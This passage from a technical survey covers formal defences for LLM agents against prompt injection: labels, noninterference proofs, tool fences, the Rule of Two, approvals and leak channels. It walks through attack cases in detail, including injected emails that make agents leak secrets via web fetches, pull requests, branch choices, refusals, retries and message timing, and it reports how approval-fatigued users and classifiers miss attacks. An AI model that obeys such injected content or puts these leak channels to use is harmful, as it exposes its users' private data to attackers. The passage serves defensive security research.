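Under this definition, removing a tool can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan emails a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection also leaks the secret through a web address. While the email tool works, the agent counts as secure because the reference agent leaks the secret too. Once the developer removes the email tool, only the injection leaks the secret, so the agent counts as insecure although it reveals no more than before. A developer also cannot judge tools one at a time. The agent that leaks Alice's account number is secure with only the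 inbox or only the fetch tool, but insecure with both.

### What PlanTERS leaves out

A verdict of "secure" for an example covers only the attack in that example. Meeting Reply is secure against an email that says "send your calendar", but Reset Code shows that a different email can defeat nearly the same assistant. Some results are much broader. The *fence theorem*, for instance, covers every plan when the monitor withdraws, before the agent acts on untrusted content, the tools that an injection could call.

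The framework also excludes several kinds of failure:

- **Hijacking without a leak.** An injection that makes the agent delete Alice's files reveals nothing to the attacker, so relative security has nothing to compare.
- **Errors by the planner.** If the planner mistakenly writes a plan that emails the reset code to a stranger, the reference agent follows the same plan. The two agents leak equally, and the comparison finds no fault.
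- **Side channels.** The framework can include the timing of the agent's steps, but not information that escapes in ways outside its model of what the attacker observes.
- **Agents without a fixed plan.** If the model chooses each call after reading the last result, as in an ordinary agent, there is no plan for a reference agent to run.
- **Tools that answer the attacker's way.** A search engine that the attacker runs could choose its reply after seeing a query containing Alice's data.

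PlanTERS lets the attacker choose which texts the model obeys and when, but the attacker must fix the timing in advance. The proofs don't cover a model whose decision to obey depends on a secret it has read. They also don't cover a deployment that breaks their assumptions, for example by treating Alice's calendar as trusted when outsiders can add invitations to it.

Security also has to be judged separately from usefulness. A monitor that blocks every call makes any agent secure relative to the reference agent, because both run under the same monitor and neither can do anything.

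### LLMbda's guarantee for every program

PlanTERS evaluates plans, while Garby and colleagues built noninterference into their language, LLMbda, and proved that every program in it has the property. A program can send prompts to a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and the conversation has one that covers everything the program has sent. Code written by the model inherits the label of the conversation that produced it.

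A language model's replies are random, so two runs may differ even when the secrets are the same, and the definition has to compare probabilities. A strict version would require the attacker to see each outcome with the same probability whatever the secrets are. But LLMbda stops a run when a label check fails, and whether a check fails can depend on a secret. Its guarantee is therefore a weaker, *termination-insensitive* property, which allows secrets to affect whether a run finishes but otherwise forbids them to affect the result.

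Let *m* be the highest label an observer may see. Two programs *e*₀ and *e*₁ are indistinguishable, written *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁, if they differ only in values that this observer may not see. The same notation applies to conversations *C*₀ and *C*₁. Let *μ*₀(*q*) and *μ*₁(*q*) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome *q*. The property, *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*, is

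TIPNI(*m*) ≜ (*C*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁ ∧ *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁ ⟹ *μ*₀ ⌣ *μ*₁)

The symbol ⌣ means *compatible*. Two sets of probabilities are compatible if a third set, *ω*, is at least as large as both for every outcome and still adds up to no more than 1. Suppose an agent replies yes or no, and Alice's secret is either 0 or 1:

| Outcome | Probability if the secret is 0 | Probability if the secret is 1 | Smallest possible *ω* |
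|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| No | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

When the secret is 1, a label check stops 30% of the runs. The probabilities are compatible, because the agent could have replied yes in the stopped runs, which would have made the columns equal. If instead every run finished and the agent said no 70% of the time, *ω* would need to be at least 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and the program would violate the property.

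The paper also proves a limit on the difference that stopped runs can cause. Half the sum of the differences between the two columns cannot exceed the average probability of stopping. Here both are 0.15. If every run finishes, the limit is zero and the probabilities in the two columns must be identical. An observer who notices that a run has stopped may still learn something, and could learn more from many attempts.

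The proof derives *ω* from an imaginary version of the program, which skips any computation as soon as its label rises above *m* and returns an empty value instead. This version therefore behaves identically for both secrets. It also produces each outcome at least as often as the real program does, because skipping a computation removes a chance to get stuck.

Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle, has verified the theorem for all programs in the language. The proof makes no assumption about what code the model writes, so the theorem holds even if the model's reply is hostile. The program that calls the model is also written in Lean. Another theorem shows that this program's outcomes have the probabilities used in the definition, provided that the model's replies follow fixed probabilities for each conversation. The guarantee still depends on a developer labeling the data sources correctly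 and putting label checks in the sensitive tools.

### What endorsement changes

LLMbda's `endorse` operation replaces a value's integrity label but leaves its confidentiality label unchanged. Endorsement lets an agent do things like pay a bill from an emailed file. In one example, a model sorts an untrusted email into a category, and the program endorses the category so that it can use the category as the subject of a reply.

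Endorsement weakens the guarantee. TIPNI(*m*) holds for every observer if the program endorses nothing, but with endorsement the theorem covers only observers who ignore integrity labels. Garby and colleagues call this result *insulated* noninterference. Secrets still cannot influence public results, whatever the attacker writes and whatever the program endorses. But the theorem no longer rules out an attacker influencing an endorsed value, such as the account that receives a payment.

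Endorsing the calendar would not allow Meeting Reply to send its email. If the calendar is labeled secret and the email tool accepts only public data, LLMbda blocks the reply, and endorsement doesn't change the calendar's confidentiality label. The same theorem would cover an operation that lowers confidentiality labels instead. Alice could then release her calendar, but the theorem would no longer guarantee confidentiality, only integrity.

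An attacker who gets the agent to run hostile code cannot make data trusted just by including an `endorse` in that code. Code built from untrusted text runs with an untrusted label, and anything it endorses keeps that label. The protection fails if the program endorses the text before turning it into code. Garby and colleagues offer a wrapper that marks each endorsed value and prevents it from being endorsed again. A second wrapper accepts only values from a fixed list of *n* items, which is meant to limit the attacker's choice to log₂ *n* bits. They have not yet proved exactly what either wrapper guarantees.

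In tests on AgentDojo's banking suite, two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded against an agent written in LLMbda. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The model had written the endorsement into the plan before the agent read the file, so running the plan endorsed the attacker's payment details. Without endorsement, the label checks stopped the attack, but they would also stop a legitimate payment described in a file. A short list of permitted values doesn't help when the agent has to pay a new account. The only reason to trust the account number in the file is the user's request, and the labels don't show whether the user would have approved that account.

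## Withdrawing tools after untrusted content is read

Labels protect Alice only if every data source has the right one. A simpler defence is a *fence*, a monitor rule that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content, meaning anything that a stranger may have written. Operating systems have long limited programs in a similar way, in case an attacker takes one over.

### Least privilege

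*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for secure design. Under *least privilege*, every program and user has only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Under *complete mediation*, the system checks every access to every object. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. A valid login may let an agent into a system, but it doesn't determine which actions the agent may take there.

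*Privilege separation* applies least privilege inside a single program. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network. OpenSSH needs full control of the machine to check passwords and open terminals, yet anyone on the internet can send it data. They split it into two processes. One handles all the network traffic and starts with no special permissions. It must request each privileged operation from the other, a small monitor. For example, it can request a signature on a message, but it never receives the private key.

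The monitor's list of acceptable requests changes as the login proceeds. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, and it accepts some requests only once. It shuts down if it receives a request that isn't on the list. Provos and colleagues examined five flaws that could have given an attacker control of the whole machine, and found that the split contained the damage from all five. Some of these flaws were unknown when they built the split.

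Like the network process, an agent's model handles untrusted input, and an attacker may take control of it. But the network process receives untrusted input from the start, while an agent can safely use all its tools until it reads untrusted content.

### The lethal trifecta

Whether a tool is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three abilities, all of them necessary, that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

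Alice's summarising agent already holds her account number. Dongol proved that the agent is secure with either of its tools alone, but it leaks the number with both. If it has only the inbox tool, it can read the attacker's email but has no way to send the number out. If it has only the tool that fetches web pages, it could send the number out, but the email never reaches it.

Users can create this combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to agents, encourages them to mix tools from different makers. Willison points out that companies usually respond to an attack on their own products by closing the channel that carried the data out, but they can't do this for combinations that users assemble. Even one connector can supply all three abilities. GitHub's connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code,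 and publish text by proposing a change to a public project.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and extends it beyond data theft. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
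- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. The table shows how Meta would restrict an email assistant and three other agents.

| Property restricted | Email assistant | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | A coding agent on company systems reads only material from approved authors |
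| B | Runs in a test environment without sensitive data | A research agent uses a browser with no saved logins |
| C | Sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel agent asks before booking, and never visits a web address it has constructed itself |

If a task needs all three properties, the developer can split it across sessions so that each one starts with an empty context. Otherwise the agent needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

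Each restriction can be weaker than it looks. A close friend can forward a stranger's message, so a list of trusted senders doesn't guarantee trusted text. Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any system that matters, so an agent without it can change things only somewhere harmless, such as a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

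That reply answers the objection, but it makes B harder to give up, because an assistant that can delete Alice's files has access to a sensitive system even if it can't read them. Meta also says that the rule does not cover lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer, and that developers should use it alongside least privilege.

### The fence theorem

Withholding a tool for a whole session also prevents the agent from using it before it has read anything dangerous. A fence withdraws the tool only when the danger begins. Dongol's monitor keeps a set *C* of the tools that the agent may use at the moment, and the developer chooses a fixed set *R* of tools to withdraw. The monitor follows three rules:

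- It allows a request to use a tool only if that tool is in *C*.
- When it allows an untrusted read, it removes every tool in *R* from *C*.
- When the agent reads a trusted input, the monitor may add tools to *C*.

For Alice's summariser, *C* starts as {Fetch, Inbox} and *R* is {Fetch}. When the agent reads the attacker's email, *C* becomes {Inbox}. If the model then tries to fetch the attacker's page, the monitor blocks the request and the account number stays private. Alice still gets her summary, because her plan doesn't involve fetching anything.

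The *fence theorem* generalises this example. An injection can't add any leak to those the plan already has (the property called relative security) if three conditions hold:

1. At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call.
2. The monitor never gives any of those tools back.
3. Each injection makes a single tool call.

The theorem holds for every plan, and the developer doesn't need to know which texts the model will obey. It assumes that the attacker cannot see refused calls and that the times when the model obeys are fixed in advance.

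The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent, whose model never obeys an injection. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it. The refusal leaves the monitor's set and the plan's position unchanged, and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent waits, and then both take the plan's next step. Every run of the real agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, emails and visible messages. The proof requires only that the tools in *R* are unavailable whenever the model's context contains untrusted text.

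The first condition is hard to meet, because a hijacked model can try any tool the agent still has. A developer who leaves a tool outside the fence needs another reason to believe an injection can't exploit it. The theorem concerns only leaks, although a fence that covers the file-deletion tool would also stop an injected deletion.

The single-call condition excludes agents in which an injection can run a program. In Dongol's *Poisoned Variable*, the plan reads a secret and a stranger's email, then sends the email back to the stranger. The fence withdraws the fetch tool but leaves the email tool, which the plan needs. The injected program overwrites the email's variable with the secret, which requires no tool call, and the plan's own message then delivers the secret to the attacker.

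A fence that refuses injected calls cannot stop this leak, because the call that causes it is part of the plan. The guarantee holds again if the injected program runs in a *sandbox*, which here means that the agent discards everything the program writes. The fence must then cover the program's requests to read untrusted sources as well as its tool calls.

### Where the fence goes

A plan can also disable tools itself, by calling a *lock* that leaves only the inbox available for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three plans for an agent that handles a stranger's email and a secret.

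| Plan | Order of steps | What an injection can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Early Fence | Lock before reading the email | Nothing |

In Late Fence, the model can send the secret in the gap between reading it and locking. In Middle Fence, the agent loses the email tool before it reads the secret, but it may already hold private data from an earlier session, and the model can send that as soon as it has read the email. Early Fence leaves no gap, provided each injection is a single call.

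The monitor's automatic fence withdraws the tools as part of allowing the read, before the content reaches the model. On a processor, a barrier against the Spectre attack can go later, just before the code that would leak. That placement doesn't work for an agent, because an injection supplies its own leaking call, and the model may make it at any time after reading the text.

Meta permits an agent to browse the internet without private data and later gain access to internal systems, provided it first gives up external communication in a one-way switch. This is the same order as in Middle Fence, where the restriction comes after the untrusted content and before the private data. The approach is safe only if the agent holds nothing private before the switch. The user's request may already break that condition, for example if Alice mentions a medical problem when she asks the agent to find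 a clinic.

### Restoring tools

An assistant that runs all day can't give up its tools permanently after reading the first email. Dongol's *Stale Loop* shows what can happen if the monitor simply restores them for the next task. Every day the agent reads a private report, posts it to Alice's own workspace, reads an email and shows it to her. The monitor restores the posting and email tools with each report and withdraws them with each email.

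1. On Monday, the agent posts the report and reads an email from the attacker. The monitor withdraws both tools.
2. On Tuesday, the new report restores both tools, but Monday's email is still in the model's context.
3. The model obeys the email and sends Tuesday's report to the attacker.

The tools became available again while the hostile text was still in the model's context. *Session Loop* does the same work but starts a fresh model session each day, which clears the context before the monitor restores the tools. The program may keep the old email in a variable, but the email is no longer in the model's context for it to obey. Dongol proves that this version is secure for any plan, as long as the model eventually stops obeying injections so that the plan can take its next step.

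A fresh session must clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, which may include more than the visible conversation. If the assistant saves notes and loads them into the next session, an attacker's instruction can survive in those notes.

### Approvals and budgets

A developer may want the agent to reply to an email after reading it. One option is to leave the email tool available but require Alice's approval to use it. This resembles another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *separation of privilege*, which says that a lock is safer if it needs two keys instead of one. They give the example of a bank's safe-deposit box. Here the agent's request is one key and Alice's approval is the other.

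What the approval covers matters a great deal. In Dongol's *Tool Approval*, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then allows the next use of the email tool, whatever the message says. The attacker's email tells the model to send Alice's private data. If the model obeys after Alice approves but before the plan sends her reply, this happens:

1. The monitor has one approval on record for the email tool.
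2. The model sends the private data to the attacker, and the monitor allows it.
3. That message uses up the approval.
4. The plan tries to send Alice's reply, and the monitor refuses.

The attacker gets the data, and Alice's real reply never goes out.

*Call Approval* fixes this by recording the exact message that Alice approved. An injected call with any other content fails and leaves the approval in place. If an injected call matches the approved message, it sends only what Alice wanted sent. As long as the model doesn't obey injections forever, the agent eventually sends every approved reply and nothing else. An attacker who can time the replies may still learn something.

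A *budget*, which limits how many times an agent may use a tool, has the same weakness as approving a tool. In *Budget Race*, the monitor allows one email per run, and the plan is to answer a meeting request with Alice's calendar. The attacker's email is a genuine meeting request that also asks for a private reset code. The model sends the code first, which uses up the budget, so the monitor refuses the planned reply.

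*Budget First* reverses the order. The plan sends the calendar before it reads any email, so no budget remains when the injection arrives. Dongol proves that this is secure against every injection that uses only the email-sending tool. This order helps only when the agent already knows what to send, so it doesn't work for a reply that depends on the email.

### How carefully people review requests

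Dongol treats Alice's approval as a trusted input. The proof for Call Approval therefore assumes that she meant to approve the message, and doesn't cover cases where she approves a harmful one without reading it.

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and 62% have at some point used a mode that skips the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

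A high approval rate could just mean that nearly all the requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

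An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study to support making that classifier the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than people working on their own code. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within the study, since the stakes were the same throughout. Even after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped strengthen the classifier, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo designed to get past it.

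Saltzer and Schroeder would probably have predicted the testers' behaviour. Their principle of *psychological acceptability* requires an interface that people can routinely use correctly. People who see dozens of nearly identical requests, almost all harmless, learn to click "approve".

Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions may work better. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read the plans, though it doesn't show that they notice attacks in them, since many probably just wanted the work done differently. If Alice approves a plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, the plan also can't contain an attacker's instruction.

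### Tasks that a fence prevents

If Alice asks her agent to read an email and reply to it, a full fence makes the task impossible. Once the agent reads the email, it loses the email-sending tool, so the monitor blocks the planned reply along with any injected message. This loss doesn't show up in a proof of relative security, because the reference agent has the same restriction.

An agent that has just read a stranger's email is in the middle of its task, so withdrawing its tools raises a problem similar to one Saltzer and Schroeder described with files. If an owner withdraws permission while someone is using a file, stopping that person at once may severely disrupt the work, but letting them finish may expose sensitive data.

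Exact approval lets the reply through, but then Alice has to read it. A developer can also keep the tool and restrict its arguments. In Dongol's *Allow-List*, the agent can still fetch web pages after reading an email, but only from the address of one newsletter, so it can't add Alice's account number to the address. But an injection can make the model fetch the newsletter only if a secret has a certain value, so an attacker who can see whether the request was made may learn something about the secret. A list of permitted addresses also doesn't help if Alice needs to answer someone new.

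The GitHub attack shows how a fence can block both an attack and the work the user wanted. Alice asks her agent to look at the open bug reports in her public project. One of them, written by an attacker, contains an instruction to put private data in a *pull request*, a proposed change that anyone can read. Dongol proves that withdrawing the pull-request tool at the first untrusted read stops the leak. The agent can still summarize the reports, but if Alice wants it to fix the bugs, it may need to open a pull request, which the fence also blocks.

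## Leaks through branches, refusals and timing

A monitor that checks labels can stop an agent from emailing Alice's private notes to a stranger, but it may still let the agent send a harmless word chosen according to those notes. This is an implicit flow, in which the path the program takes reveals the information. Refused calls, the number of messages and when they arrive can also reveal private data.

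### Tagged Branch

Tagged Branch, one of Dongol's small agents, follows the dual-LLM pattern and has labels like CaMeL's. Its plan has four steps:

1. Read Alice's notes, which the interpreter labels private.
2. Read the attacker's email, which it labels public.
3. Ask the quarantined model a question about both. The answer is private, because one of its inputs is.
4. If the answer is 1, send the attacker the number 1. Otherwise send 0.

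Suppose the notes contain either 0 or 1. An uncompromised model would answer from the email alone, so the attacker would get the same number whatever the notes contained. The injection makes the model answer 1 exactly when the notes contain 1. Before each message, the monitor checks the label of the number in it. The planner wrote both numbers into the plan before anything read the notes, so both are public. The monitor therefore allows either message, and the attacker learns what the notes contain from the number that arrives.

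The attacker only has to receive the message. It carries a single bit, but that bit could reveal whether Alice has accepted another job. The plan is also ordinary, since many assistants would read a message, consult private data and choose between two stock replies.

Dongol proved that this leak exists in a small model of CaMeL's NORMAL mode, in which labels follow data from one value to the next. CaMeL's STRICT mode also labels values by the conditions that control them. In Tagged Branch, a private answer controls which number the agent sends, so STRICT mode should treat both numbers as private inside the branch, and the monitor would block the agent from sending either.

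But then the agent couldn't send an honest answer either. The same thing happens in *Tagged Dual LLM*, where the agent tries to send the quarantined model's answer directly. Dongol proves that this agent is secure however the model behaves, but only because the monitor refuses every reply. STRICT mode would also block fixed messages inside any branch that depends on private data, so an assistant that checks Alice's calendar before accepting or declining an invitation would need her approval for each answer. Dongol leaves STRICT mode to future work, so the proofs don't show that it closes the leak.

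FIDES deliberately leaves this channel open, guaranteeing confidentiality only for copied data. Garby and colleagues also object to its option to let yes-or-no values through a policy, because nobody can tell in a given run whether such a value is a leak or the release the developer intended. The FIDES evaluation kept that option off.

### The branch a program skips

The usual way to track conditions is a *program-counter label*, which is attached to the program's current position. When the program enters a branch that depends on a secret, this label becomes secret, and so does anything the program assigns or sends before the branch ends. Garby and colleagues describe CaMeL's interpreter as working this way. It blocks an email that the program tries to send inside a branch that depends on the customer's account balance. They also found a leak that the interpreter doesn't stop, in which the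 branch changes a variable instead of sending anything.

The program below has the structure they describe. The balance is secret, and everything else starts out public.

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(stranger, "hello")
```

| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
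| Start | `rich` is True, public; `tmp` is True, public | `rich` is True, public; `tmp` is True, public |
| `if balance > threshold` | The branch runs under a secret condition: `tmp` becomes False, secret | The program skips the branch: `tmp` stays True, public |
| `if tmp` | The program skips the branch: `rich` stays True, public | The branch runs under a public condition: `rich` becomes False, public |
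| `if rich` | The condition is public, so the email goes out | The program skips the branch, so no email goes out |

In both runs `rich` ends up public, and its value shows whether the balance is above the threshold. The stranger learns this from whether an email arrives.

The interpreter correctly labels every assignment it executes, but the leak comes from the assignments it skips. When the balance is high, `rich` keeps its value because of a secret condition, but the program skips the assignment that would have marked it as secret. When the balance is low, the program executes that assignment, but the condition on `tmp` looks public because the program skipped the earlier assignment to `tmp`.

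According to Garby and colleagues, J. S. Fenton described this example in 1974, Dorothy Denning rewrote it as conventional code in 1976, and other researchers rediscovered it decades later. Garby's group found the flaw in CaMeL by studying its interpreter, so it affects working software as well as a mathematical model. Their program is a demonstration rather than code from an attack. A hostile email can't add such code to a CaMeL plan, because the planner never reads the email. But a planner could write something similar by accident, since programmers often set a flag in one branch and test it later.

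One remedy is to analyse both branches before the program runs, so that the analysis includes the skipped assignment. This could work for CaMeL, because its plan is complete before execution starts. It suits an agent less well if the model keeps writing code during the run.

LLMbda instead uses a rule called *no-high-upgrade*, which Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan introduced for ordinary programs. The rule stops a run if the program tries to change something public while in a branch that depends on a secret. In the example, a high balance stops the run at `tmp = False` and a low balance lets it finish, but the stranger gets no email in either case.

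LLMbda applies the rule to the agent's conversation with the model. In one test, the program tells the model to remember that *x* is false and then, only if a secret is true, sends a second message telling it to set *x* to true. The interpreter refuses to add the second message to the public conversation. Marking the conversation as secret instead would make that run safe, but the label itself would then depend on the secret, because the conversation would stay public if the secret were false and the program sent no second message.

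The rule therefore stops some runs in which nothing would have leaked. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, mention a later variant, *permissive upgrade*, that stops fewer of them. Stopping also leaks a little information, because in the example the run stops only when the balance is high.

### Retries

Most information-flow guarantees, including LLMbda's, allow the one-bit leak that can occur when a run is stopped. This is a small leak for a single run, but agents often retry when a plan fails, so the leaks can add up.

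In CaMeL, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter handles retries, and labels don't reach that code. Each new attempt starts with clean labels, even though its plan depends on an error from the previous attempt. If the policy blocks an attempt only when a secret has a certain property, the failure carries one bit of information about that secret into the next attempt. Garby and colleagues point out that repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret, provided that someone can observe which attempts failed or later behaviour that depends on those failures. At one new bit per attempt, 14 attempts could be enough to reveal a four-digit code.

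To limit this leak, CaMeL censors the error messages that reach the planner. This reduces what each failure can reveal, but even an empty error message shows that the attempt failed, and Garby and colleagues note that the censoring gives no formal guarantee.

Limiting retries does bound the leak. With at most *k* attempts, the pattern of successes and failures carries at most *k* bits. It carries fewer if the agent stops at the first success, because the pattern then shows only which attempt succeeded, if any, and there are *k* + 1 possibilities. Five attempts would then reveal at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. The limit has to cover every run that uses the same secret, or an attacker could get more attempts by sending another email. A limit also makes the agent give up on some tasks that one more attempt would have completed. Trident's budget for success and failure signals is a limit of this kind.

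Garby and colleagues avoid live retries. Their agent, Randori, first practises on artificial data, where every tool response is trustworthy. It revises its plan there as often as it needs to, then runs the final version once on the real data, so no retry can depend on a real secret. Running the plan once also prevents the agent from repeating a payment that went through before a later step failed. But the agent can't repair an error that appears only with real data. The practice stage also doesn't raise label violations, so a plan can pass it and still stop during the real run.

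### Refusals that an attacker can see

A monitor can leak a secret through the calls it refuses. Tagged Dual LLM never sends the attacker anything, because every reply has a private label. But if the refused request appears in an error message or a public log, and the quarantined model has quoted Alice's notes in the reply, the attacker can read them there. Dongol proves that this agent leaks when the attacker sees the refused request with its contents, and is secure when the attacker sees only which tool the monitor refused.

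In other agents, the name of a refused tool can be enough to leak private information. In *Permission Probe*, Alice has a private setting that decides whether her agent may use an internal tool. The plan never uses that tool, and outsiders can't see the tool run. An injected email makes the model call it, and the monitor allows or refuses the call according to the setting. An attacker who sees that the monitor refused this tool learns Alice's setting. If refusals are invisible, the agent is secure against every injection.

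The obvious remedy is to hide refusals from outsiders, as the fence theorem assumes. Developers can still keep a private log, which they need to investigate attacks. Deciding what to tell the agent is harder. If it doesn't learn that a call failed, it can't correct the call or explain to Alice why her reply never went out. If it does, its next message to an outsider may depend on the refusal. Dongol's proofs exclude a model that uses the monitor's responses to decide when to obey an injection.

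An allowed read can also leak data. In *Conditional Fetch*, an injected program reads one of two web pages, depending on Alice's secret. An attacker who runs the servers for both pages learns the secret by seeing which page is requested. The program sends no message, and running it in a sandbox doesn't prevent the leak. A monitor can prevent it by refusing reads from the attacker's sites once the agent has read untrusted content, but then the agent can't use those sites for legitimate work either.

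### The number and timing of messages

Whether an agent is secure depends on what the attacker can observe, so Dongol defines three kinds of attacker. Each definition also specifies which pairs of runs to compare.

| Attacker | What the attacker sees | Which runs the definition compares |
|---|---|---|
| Event-level | The contents and order of messages | Runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between one read and the next |
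| Step-level | Also the step at which each message goes out | Runs that take the same number of steps and read untrusted content at the same steps |
| With views | Also refused requests, or which source the agent reads | The same runs as for the step-level attacker |

The third column matters because a leak can fall outside the comparison. In Allow-List, for example, an injection can make the model request the permitted newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. Suppose the plan then sends a fixed message when it finishes. An attacker who can see both web requests and messages observes two events if the secret is 0 and one if it isn't.

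Anyone could tell these runs apart by counting their messages. The event-level definition misses this leak because it doesn't compare runs whose counts differ. The step-level definition catches it because the two runs take the same number of steps, and at one of those steps only one run sends an allowed request. Neither definition catches every leak through the number of messages or through whether a run ends.

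An extra message does no harm if the agent would send it regardless of the secret. *Auto-Reply* sends everyone Alice's calendar by design, and an injection makes it send a second reply. The agent still counts as secure because the second reply contains either the calendar again or the attacker's own words.

Timing breaks the guarantee of Call Approval, the agent that may send only the exact reply Alice has approved. Suppose its memory also contains a private value *s*, and the attacker's email tells the model to send *s* before the plan sends the reply.

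- If *s* differs from the approved reply, the monitor refuses the injected call. The plan then sends the reply at the usual step.
- If *s* is the same as the approved reply, the monitor allows the injected call. The reply goes out one step early, and the monitor refuses the plan's own copy because the approval has been used.

The attacker receives one message with the same words in both cases. Dongol proves that the agent is secure against an event-level attacker, who can't time the message and so learns nothing from it. But an attacker who notices that the message arrived earlier learns that *s* equals the reply. This is almost no use against a long password, because it tests only one guess. If *s* is a yes or a no and Alice has approved the reply "yes", the timing reveals *s* completely.

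The delay was measured here in steps of a model, not in seconds on a real mail server. A real attacker would have to detect one step among the ordinary delays of the language model and the network. A developer could remove the signal by holding every approved reply until a fixed time, but each reply would then take as long as the slowest case.

A step-level attacker sees more than an event-level one, but an agent proved secure against the first can still leak to the second. Suppose a secret determines whether the agent takes an extra internal step, and an injection also makes the agent send that secret to the attacker as a single bit. Runs with and without the extra step have different lengths, so the step-level definition never compares them and the agent passes. The event-level definition does compare them, which exposes the leak. Dongol proves that the two definitions give the same verdict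 if, in both the real and the reference agent, the attacker's input alone determines when messages and reads occur.

### What an agent leaves unchanged

Shim and colleagues tested a leak of this general kind on working language models, without any prompt injection. An outsider gives the agent a shared page that mixes true and invented claims about someone, and asks it to correct the page against its private records. The agent deletes the invented claims. It writes nothing private, but the outsider can infer that the remaining claims are true. This works only if the outsider can see the page afterwards and already has some plausible claims to put on it.

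The researchers tested this in 105 simulated scenarios, three times each. One defence used a detailed prompt instructing the agent to verify identities and wait for consent. Earlier attacks had extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items from an agent with this prompt, but disclosure by omission revealed 75.6%. The prompt explained how to handle requests for information, and tidying a page didn't look like such a request.

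Their own defence, FlowSeal, runs its check in code that intercepts every tool call. It labels records by owner and tracks which ones the agent has read. Before the agent writes to a recipient the owner hasn't authorised, a separate language model compares the protected records with the proposed text. This checker looks for copies, paraphrases and anything that confirms or denies a record. It replies only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal something about the records. With FlowSeal, disclosure by omission fell to 2.3% of sensitive items.

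The confidentiality theorem for FlowSeal assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, so the guarantee depends on a model's judgement. Shim and colleagues report that paraphrases sometimes get past the checker, and suggest that an attacker might spread one fact over several harmless-looking messages. They leave prompt injection and side channels such as traffic analysis out of scope.

They also tried the attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts. An existing defence based on a model's advice let through 34.7% of the sensitive facts, and FlowSeal let through none. A fact counted as leaked only if the agent wrote it to Notion word for word. The test shows that the attack works on live services, but it doesn't separately measure what an observer could learn from omissions.

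When FlowSeal blocks a write, the agent rewrites the text and tries again. In tests with a different attack, the average run needed 57.1 model calls instead of 46.7 and cost 10.9 cents instead of 9.2. Each one-word verdict can still give the agent a bit of information about the records, so a strict limit on disclosure would have to count the retries too.

FlowSeal's larger drawback was that agents using it often withheld records they should have shared. In tests where the owner would consent if asked, they shared 32.7% of such records, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences. They also asked for consent less often. On harmless tasks that needed no private data, FlowSeal's utility was 72.4%, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

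### Measuring how much escapes

Shim and colleagues measure the share of sensitive items that leak, the share of runs with at least one leak, and how early the leaks occur. These figures are easy to interpret, but they depend on which attacks are used and how another language model classifies disclosures. An item can be anything from a yes-or-no answer to a full diagnosis, so the share of items leaked doesn't measure how much an observer has learned.

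A bound in bits, such as Trident's, covers attacks nobody has tried, but it is often too loose to be useful. LLMbda's limit on what stopped runs can reveal applies to only one run at a time. Neither measures how strongly a secret influenced a language model's answer. *GIF* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much information flows through the model's own computation, which might let a monitor tell whether an answer depends heavily on Alice's notes or barely at all.

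## Attacks that stay within the approved plan

Branches can leak Alice's secrets and give an attacker some control over what her agent does. Control-flow integrity stops the attacker from adding an action to the plan, but untrusted content can still affect which branch the agent takes and which values it puts in a tool call. The agent also needs data-flow integrity to keep the outcome within what Alice authorised.

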